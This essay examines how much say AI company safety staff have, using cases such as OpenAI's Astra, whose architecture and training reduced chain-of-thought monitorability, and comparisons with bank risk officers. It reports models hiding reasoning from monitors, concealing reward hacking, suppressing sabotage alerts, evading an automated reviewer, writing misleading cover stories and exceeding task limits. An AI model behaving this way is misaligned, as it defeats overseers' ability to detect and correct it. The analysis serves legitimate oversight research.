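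Companies like the technique because it saves money. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

OpenAI has not published how often Astra loops. In response to the first reports, Pachocki said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from these statements that Astra makes three or four loops. It also cites the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary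 64-layer model. If that is right, the limit protects monitorability for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. In the example above, going from 4 loops to 32 adds no layers. Huginn, an academic model, was trained with up to 32 loops and can use 64. A company has to train a new model to make an ordinary one deeper. People who helped plan a looped model might therefore care less about its first setting than about a written limit for later versions.

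### What happened to Astra's monitorability

The system card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the tests, Astra performs a task and a second model uses the chain of thought to judge what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. The score combines the share of real cases this monitor catches with the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so flagging everything doesn't produce a good score. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also tends to write less in its chain of thought, sometimes almost nothing, which gives the monitor little evidence.

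Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave its models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed in only 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the trivia question it had to answer. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

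Monitors do far better when they also see the model's actions. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's services, and a sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt. Korbak, who studied the problem at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in October, still wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, he saw no good substitute for reading chains of thought.

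Lower monitorability also weakens later tests. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned partly because of a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this makes the result hard to trust. A model that reveals less can be flagged less often without behaving any better. Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't have this weakness. When an automated reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of trials and Astra never did.

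OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This control grew during RL, unlike in earlier models, and it goes together with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Korbak likewise attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to solve problems that would take a person about ten times as long as those earlier models could solve. The institute cautioned that some of the test problems may have been in the training data.

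The critics have two main reasons for doubt. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to be a continuation of the earlier trend, and that OpenAI's own research in March found that RL reduces a model's control over its reasoning. It suggests other possible causes, including training data that now contains many descriptions of companies reading chains of thought. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an experiment in which models had to keep track of a number through a series of small sums without writing out their reasoning. Astra could follow a series about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. This proves nothing by itself, as the post says, but it is surprising for a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth.

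The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use recurrent depth. OpenAI could do this on a small scale, but outsiders can't because they don't know the design. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the model would have been almost as hard to monitor even if safety staff had persuaded the company not to use recurrent depth. Influence over the RL would have helped them more.

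### Whether safety staff had a say

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had anticipated this kind of trade-off. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), it asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Pachocki was a co-author. Korbak was then at the AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, and both later joined OpenAI. The Information, which revealed Astra's design, noted that the paper had cited research on a technique similar to Astra's.

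OpenAI has done the testing and reporting in considerable detail. It also explained how it weighed monitorability before releasing Astra. It accepted the loss of monitorability because Astra seemed more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. It promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not name the limit. It has published much less about how it weighed monitorability before training Astra.

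Public sources don't show whether OpenAI consulted its safety staff before it chose recurrent depth. The Information reported that the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI, but the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* don't identify who was concerned or show whether they spoke up before training began. The limit on looping suggests that somebody considered monitorability at the design stage. That may have been a safety team, or it may have been Pachocki, who runs research as chief scientist and wouldn't have needed a safety team to persuade him. OpenAI may also have limited looping partly for efficiency, since some research on looped models suggests that a small number of loops makes the best use of compute. Astra therefore isn't evidence that safety staff had no say in how it was trained.

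Around the launch, Korbak posted that he had spent the past few weeks looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. He evidently had results from different points in the RL run, because he could tell that the control had grown during it. This is good access, but he seems to have started only a few weeks before launch, which is late for changing the run.

Safety staff with a full say in training decisions might still not have objected. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former head of mission alignment, considers readable chains of thought too fragile to depend on and opposes making it a principle to keep them readable. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it early while nothing can replace it. When a company goes ahead, outsiders learn much less about its safety staff's influence if the staff disagree than if they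 all object.

Redwood Research has proposed disclosures that would make such cases easier to judge. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would clear them, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Outside experts would check the depth of the company's most capable models, including internal prototypes. The experts wouldn't need to see the designs, because they could interview employees and give employees a way to report false claims. Safety staff could also cite the policy in planning meetings.

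### Google's accidental penalty

Taking part in planning a training run helps little when the run departs from the plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's practice is not to penalize that reasoning, and the company presented the accident as an example of why.

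Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

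If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model probably wrote about each shortcut more briefly or in milder words, which would explain why alarming language declined so much faster than the number of shortcuts mentioned. A safety team that counted alarming words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

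Google's staff had to see into the training process to notice this because, as with o3, a test of the final model alone would have missed the trend. Samples from the beginning and end of the run would have shown the increase but not its cause, since a model might also write less because it no longer needs to, which is roughly OpenAI's explanation for Astra. To attribute the increase to the penalty, the staff had to know that the grader could see the reasoning, which nobody had intended. They could also look at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, where mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

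Google hasn't said which team found the problem, so the case shows that access is valuable but not that a safety team had influence. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Anthropic has also reported accidentally putting pressure on a chain of thought. OpenAI is only "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. Pressure can also be indirect. Pachocki explained that reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages.

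Tests of the finished model may not reveal such effects, because the right test may not exist yet. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this control.

### The power to stop a run at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face is the best public evidence that safety staff can delay training. OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. The response included the two-week pause in RL and the longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted the large run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and admitted that the changes brought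 "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to clear an activity or pause it, which amounts to a continuing power to stop runs. The rule also shifts the burden of proof, because activity stops if nobody can find out in time whether it is safe. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a safety team is usually at a disadvantage when it recommends waiting.

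The power is narrower than a role in planning because it covers only activity already under way, not choices about architecture or data. It may also come too late, since a fast-moving agent could have an hour to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. OpenAI has not explained who decides if the research team wants to continue and the safety team doesn't.

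The rule also depends on the monitor identifying serious cases. In the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring from giving an incident top priority, the level at which the system pages people. The 30 minutes start only when someone is paged, so decisions that make a model harder to monitor can weaken the staff's power to stop it later.

Access doesn't explain where this power came from. OpenAI was already monitoring its main RL runs before the break-in but had never paused development over safety. It didn't extend the monitoring to every RL run with tools until after the break-in, so the wider access resulted from the incident.

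Formal rules explain more. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. This fits OpenAI's decision to tighten restrictions on Astra on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out that level. But according to the system card, OpenAI introduced the first strict controls after the break-in, before it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, so that threshold can't have triggered them. Astra also had no part in the break-in.

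OpenAI plays down the incident's role, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had underscored their urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) similarly relayed the company's view that it was tightening its standards because models were becoming more capable. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems, and a company has an obvious interest in presenting such a pause as foresight. Most likely the break-in persuaded executives to pause training, and they then adopted rules and paid for monitoring that let staff stop things themselves.

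Safety teams at other companies can't count on an incident like this. They can't fully rely on formal rules either, because a company can change its own rules. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

Influential allies probably mattered less than they had for the Superalignment team, which had more trouble getting chips after it lost Sutskever's support. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that several senior safety figures had recently left OpenAI, including Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. But the duty to pause falls on whichever members of the three teams answer the page.

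## What review boards and vetoes add

OpenAI's executives gave their staff the power to pause suspicious activity, and they could take that power back. Access is even easier to remove. A researcher who can open every checkpoint of a model today may be locked out tomorrow. The main objection to putting access first is that researchers with no right to it have it only at their managers' discretion, and managers tend to withdraw it from people who become a nuisance.

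The invented numbers from the earlier example give a rough idea of how much this matters. A team with early access but no veto had an influence of 0.42, a team with a veto but late access had 0.20, and a team with neither had 0.12. Suppose executives sometimes cut the first team back to late access, and let $f$ be the share of models for which it keeps early access. Its average influence is then $0.42f + 0.12(1-f)$, which exceeds 0.20 when $f$ is above about 0.27. The first team would therefore have more influence than the team with the veto even if it lost early access to 70% of models.

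This assumes that executives withdraw access roughly at random. If they withdraw it mainly for models with serious flaws, because staff complain about those models, the team may see nine models in ten and still miss the one with serious flaws.

A formal right might protect a team against this. This right usually takes the form of a review board, which examines decisions before the company acts on them. Some boards can veto a decision, while others can only make recommendations.

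### The early release in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that had to approve new models before release. Microsoft released a model in India without completing the required review. Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi, call the model an early version of ChatGPT, while thezvi identifies it as GPT-4.

OpenAI's board of directors learned of the missing review by accident. An employee pulled one director, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

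The joint board had the right to review the release but no practical way to enforce it, since Microsoft already had the model. A veto only stops people who wait for permission, but a company can make it harder to bypass by requiring a key held by the reviewers to put any model online. This amounts to giving the reviewers control of access. The directors could have demanded an explanation or disciplined executives, but only once they knew about the release. The employee who told McCauley about it had no authority to intervene.

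Directors also reportedly heard that features of GPT-4 had passed safety review when they had not. False information can do more damage than none, because a director who believes a review has taken place has no reason to ask about it. A director can guard against this fairly easily by asking for the review documents instead of accepting a summary.

Executives can also use a safety team's authority without asking the team. In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike then messaged him, urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the effort. A team that only has the right to hear about plans is easy to misrepresent, because there is no record of formal approval to check.

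### The directors who fired Altman

A board's right to dismiss the chief executive is one of the strongest formal powers in a company. OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023, with evidence from Sutskever, who had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman and Brockman. The dismissal still failed because most of the staff sided with Altman, and the company would have been worth little without its researchers.

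The dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, not whether a particular model was safe, so it is weak evidence about ordinary launch decisions. But it does show a limit of the formula in the worked example, because a board can have the facts and the right to decide and still lose if the people who have to carry out its decision refuse.

An investigation of Altman's conduct followed his return, but OpenAI released no report. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed all the directors who joined afterwards had been briefed on it orally. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Whoever is right, a director who has only been briefed orally has no document to consult in a later dispute.

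Staff have also used the threat of leaving to stop a plan. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a fundraising scheme, called the "countries plan" internally, that would have made governments compete to pay for the company's technology. Brockman says it was never a serious proposal, but Farrow and Marantz found that executives had raised it with at least one potential donor. The company dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser there, thought Altman had always given more weight to losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers. These employees had no veto, but they had influence because they were hard to replace, as Curi's account of scarce researchers would suggest. This kind of influence probably works best when many people object to the same thing.

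### Who decides on paper

OpenAI now has two main internal bodies for decisions about safeguards and releases. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, and that company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models.

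This arrangement separates information from authority, much as in the India case. The advisory group is close to the evidence but cannot block anything, while the committee can delay a launch but depends on briefings from the executives it is supposed to check. The arrangement could work well if those briefings are complete, but the committee's right to delay would be of very little use if they resemble the ones McCauley got. The rules may also change soon, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite them.

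The directors' independence matters too. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, and according to the New Yorker passages in thezvi, all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. A foundation director who wants to delay a launch for the sake of the mission therefore usually also serves on the board of the company, which would lose revenue from the delay.

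Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust therefore received the report itself instead of a summary, but only after the decision had been made. Anthropic has since revised the policy. At Google DeepMind, two executives, Ibrahim and King, chair the council that evaluates the company's projects, so the review is not independent of management either.

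Even a clearly written right can be weakened by another document. While at OpenAI, before he founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. His top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI first. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. The clause stayed in the charter, but OpenAI could no longer be sure it would be able to act on it.

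### Posts and teams that disappear

Management that can withdraw a team's access can also abolish the team or replace its head. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Achiam had led, in February 2026. It had earlier dissolved the Superalignment team and another that worked on readiness for human-level AI. In July 2024 it removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses dangerous capabilities, without announcing the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the team.

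An OpenAI employee who posts as roon offered a more innocent explanation of such changes in a comment quoted by thezvi. According to roon, teams usually dissolve because of the people involved rather than the team's function, and the alignment team is one of the largest and most compute-rich research programmes at the company. This is plausible. If the staff keep their projects, compute and access when a team closes, they may lose only the team's name. That would support the view that a team's place in the organization chart matters little.

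A formal role may protect safety work more than it protects the person doing it, because a standing duty, such as assessing each model before launch, is easier to pass on than a research programme. When OpenAI replaced Mądry, company policy still required the assessments, so someone had to do them. The Mission Alignment team appears to have had no say over training or releases, so launches did not depend on replacing it.

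### Warnings before Hugging Face

Perhaps the best evidence for formal authority is a warning that OpenAI's executives did not act on. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

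The two employees had enough access to know what the monitoring covered and to see the gap early, but they had no authority to delay testing until someone closed it.

Better monitoring would probably have helped. On the day of the letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That would have been ample time under OpenAI's new rule on pausing suspicious activity. But detecting an attack in a replay is easier than detecting a live one, because the engineers knew what kind of attack to look for. A monitor that catches one known attack may also raise many false alarms on ordinary work.

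These employees may also have seemed less persuasive at the time than they do in hindsight. Executives at a large AI company probably hear many warnings, most of which never lead to an incident, and newspapers report the ones that came true. But the reported reply gave the schedule as the reason for going ahead and did not dispute the warning. A right to delay would make a difference in that situation. OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from the same group's leader, Greg Casar of Texas, did not mention the warnings.

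### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had unusually good access but little protection. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported their dismissal on 1 October.

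OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers over safety concerns. In its fullest public denial, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and never has. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and repeated that the firings were not retaliation. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in the handling of research information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

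OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, and press reports differ. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin relayed that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

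The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and specifically denied leaking the story about Astra's architecture to The Information. They also wrote that the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, and that OpenAI's policies for investigating it "were being developed in real time".

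Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable. According to the letter, OpenAI board members and executives supported this work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
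- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI could be right about one of these three cases and wrong about another. Wang's account is the easiest to check, since her request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both be on record. Balesni's managers would know what he had told them. The Signal chats are harder to assess because disappearing messages remove the evidence that could have cleared the researchers. Such messages are an ordinary privacy setting, and using them doesn't prove a leak, but a company worried about its designs has some reason to be alarmed by them.

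OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, and even Anthropic's agreement with METR protects model architectures. If someone at OpenAI passed such designs to an outsider without permission, most employers would consider that serious, whatever the motive. But CNBC noted that all three had posted publicly in September about safety or in favour of pacing development, so they had reason to wonder about the timing. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review testing either account.

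The law probably gave the people OpenAI fired little protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but does not protect those who go to private third parties or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect that second group, but withheld judgment on whether the firings were right. A safety researcher whose job is to work with METR or Redwood therefore has less legal protection for sharing information with them than for reporting the same information to a regulator.

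In their letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups.

The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. It told reporters on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and in November it announced the pilots with METR and three other organizations. It is unknown whether the firings narrowed the terms of those pilots.

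They also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI says it encourages people to raise concerns, but fear can spread even if every dismissal was justified, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. In the worked example, if a team with early access kept half of its findings to itself, its influence would fall from 0.42 to 0.21, about the same as that of the late team with a veto.

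Formal authority would not necessarily have saved Korbak and Balesni's jobs, since a company can also dismiss a member of a review board. But the board would still exist, and the replacement would have the same right to see the next model's results. Much of what Korbak and Balesni contributed was personal, including their knowledge of the Hugging Face investigation and their contacts at other organizations, and was lost when they left. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have helped both sides, since the researchers could have followed it and OpenAI could have cited it if they broke it.

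### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, many of the people who knew the newest models best doubted that anyone could release them safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

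Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and pointed out that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic also argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

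These employees may have access but no influence, since they see the danger and executives keep training. But the models they worry about were still unreleased, which could mean that their doubts influenced executives somewhat, or that executives reached the same view on their own from the same test results. Mills' sources are anonymous, and not all of them work on safety or even at the two companies, so her report doesn't show how safety teams in particular fared.

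Anthropic's point about internal use reveals a gap in the powers of review boards. The joint board that Microsoft bypassed was responsible for reviewing releases, and OpenAI gave its board committee the power to delay them. Neither power covers a model that a company trains and uses internally but never releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at the time. If companies start keeping their best models to themselves, a veto over launches will matter less, and safety staff will need a say in training and internal use.

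### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, as relayed in Jackson (2026), *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. She said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

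The information behind the decision is clearer here than in most cases. Tests of a nearly finished model showed it doing worse than its predecessors on two specific kinds of behaviour. This seems to be the kind of clear measurement Leike had wanted, and it shows that late testing can still change a release.

Who made the decision is less clear. Jain explained it publicly, which suggests that safety staff were closely involved. No account of the cancellation credits the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, though either may have taken part. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

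Executives also had their own reasons to agree. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. The earlier Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI was giving up only an improvement to its product. The company was under unusual scrutiny after months of incidents with its agents, and it had paused development of other models over similar concerns.

A veto makes a difference only when executives want to go ahead and the reviewers don't, and nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-6.1. No AI company appears to have documented a case in which a review board stopped a launch against the wishes of its chief executive. Such boards may still have an effect, because engineers may fix or withdraw a model they expect a board to reject, but we would see the same lack of cases if executives could safely ignore the boards.

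## Evidence from banks and NASA

AI companies are too few and publish too little for anyone to compare how dozens of safety teams fared. Banks employed people to restrain profitable risk-taking long before AI companies had safety teams, and NASA has had safety offices on and off since the early 1960s. Their records show in more detail what happens to staff who have formal standing but lack money or information.

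### Risk officers at 72 American banks

Policymakers and academics partly blamed the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 on weak risk management. Some suspected that banks had appointed risk managers to satisfy regulators, while trading desks and executives kept the power. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, had tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime lending but couldn't restrain them.

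Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks with stronger risk managers took less risk. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies (firms that own banks), which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each firm on a six-item index for every year from 1994 to 2009, mainly using company filings.

| Item in the index | What it mainly measures |
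|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent | Formal post |
| The officer is an executive officer | Rank |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | Rank |
| The officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | Rank |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | Directors' knowledge |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average across the banks | Directors' attention |

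The researchers weighted the items using principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the items vary together. They therefore didn't have to judge which items were most important.

Most of the index concerns the risk officer's post and rank. The two committee items come closer to measuring access to information, but they describe the directors. No item records the size of the risk officer's staff, their budget or which trading records they could open. A bank could get a high score even if its risk staff learned of large trades a week late. The index can therefore suggest whether rank and board oversight matter, but not whether rank matters more than access.

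The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7% a day. The researchers estimated

$$T_{j,t} = \alpha + \beta R_{j,t-1} + \gamma X_{j,t-1} + \mu_j + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{j,t}$$

where $T$ is the tail risk of bank $j$ in year $t$ and $R$ is its index score the year before. $X$ stands for other features of the bank, such as its size, profits and bad loans. The term $\mu_j$ absorbs anything about a bank that never changes, $\tau_t$ absorbs whatever affected all banks in a given year, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. If stronger risk management goes with lower risk, $\beta$ is negative.

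Banks with a higher index had less tail risk. Without $\mu_j$, $\beta$ was −0.009. The index had a standard deviation of 0.282, so a bank that scored one standard deviation higher had about 5% less tail risk, losing roughly 4.4% on its worst days instead of 4.7%. With $\mu_j$ included, $\beta$ was −0.022 and the reduction was about 13%. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had a smaller share of bad loans and higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008.

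These effects are moderate, and individual banks often depart from the pattern. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue in 2008, had scored 0.48 before the crisis, and Wells Fargo had scored 1.27. But Wachovia had scored 0.83, well above the average of about 0.67, and it was close to failure when Wells Fargo agreed to buy it.

Having a chief risk officer did not guarantee a bank's safety. In 1994 only 40% of the banks had one, but by 2008, in the middle of the crisis, all of them did.

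Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with better oversight, while higher profits went mainly with higher relative pay. Over the longer period, only pay had a clear link with tail risk, and neither did once they included $\mu_j$. The results changed little when they added a seventh item to the index, whether the bank's main management risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

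The pay figures are rough because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and in a typical year about seven in ten banks had no risk officer in that group. For those banks, the researchers estimated the risk officer's pay from another executive's. With that caveat, the crisis results suggest that directors who know finance and meet often are at least as useful as a highly ranked risk officer. Such directors have both knowledge and the right to overrule executives, a right that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, lacks.

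### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

One objection is that a bank's caution may explain both why it takes fewer risks and why it hires a powerful risk officer. But a bank that plans to take large risks also has more reason to hire a strong officer to manage them, which could make risk officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to see which was more common. If banks matched their risk managers to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened risk management the most. Instead, their risk management scores stayed lower than those of other banks for years and rose no faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable, which makes the objection more serious.

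A stable attitude can't explain the results that include $\mu_j$, though, because they compare each bank only with itself in other years. Their weakness is that scores within a bank changed little. Fixed differences between banks, common trends and the other variables account for about 95% of the variation in the index, so the estimate depends on the remaining 5%. A change of a full standard deviation within one bank would be unusual, so the 13% reduction probably overstates what a bank could expect from promoting its risk officer.

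A bank's attitude to risk is harder to rule out as the explanation if it changes over time. A new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same year. To separate a bank's score from its own appetite for risk, the researchers used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened risk management the most tended to have higher scores in later years. When the researchers used only the part of each bank's score predicted by this peer trend, higher scores still went with lower tail risk, but the estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

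This method assumes that the changes at similar banks affected a bank's later risk only through its risk management. That is debatable, because a 1999 law that may have prompted some of the rise also removed restrictions on what banks could do, and banks of different sizes may have used the new freedom differently. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk managers restrain risk and that changing attitudes shape both risk management and risk, but they conclude only that changing attitudes can't be the whole explanation.

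A later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), found it unclear what makes a risk function strong. The limited evidence suggested that its strength depends on how the bank as a whole is governed. Any comparison of AI companies would have the same problem, because executives who worry about their models are more likely to give the safety team a senior head, early access and plenty of compute, and also more likely to delay a release without being asked.

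### Two risk groups with the same formal role

A field study can better show how influence arises, because researchers can watch people with similar formal positions. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo compared the risk management groups of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialities.

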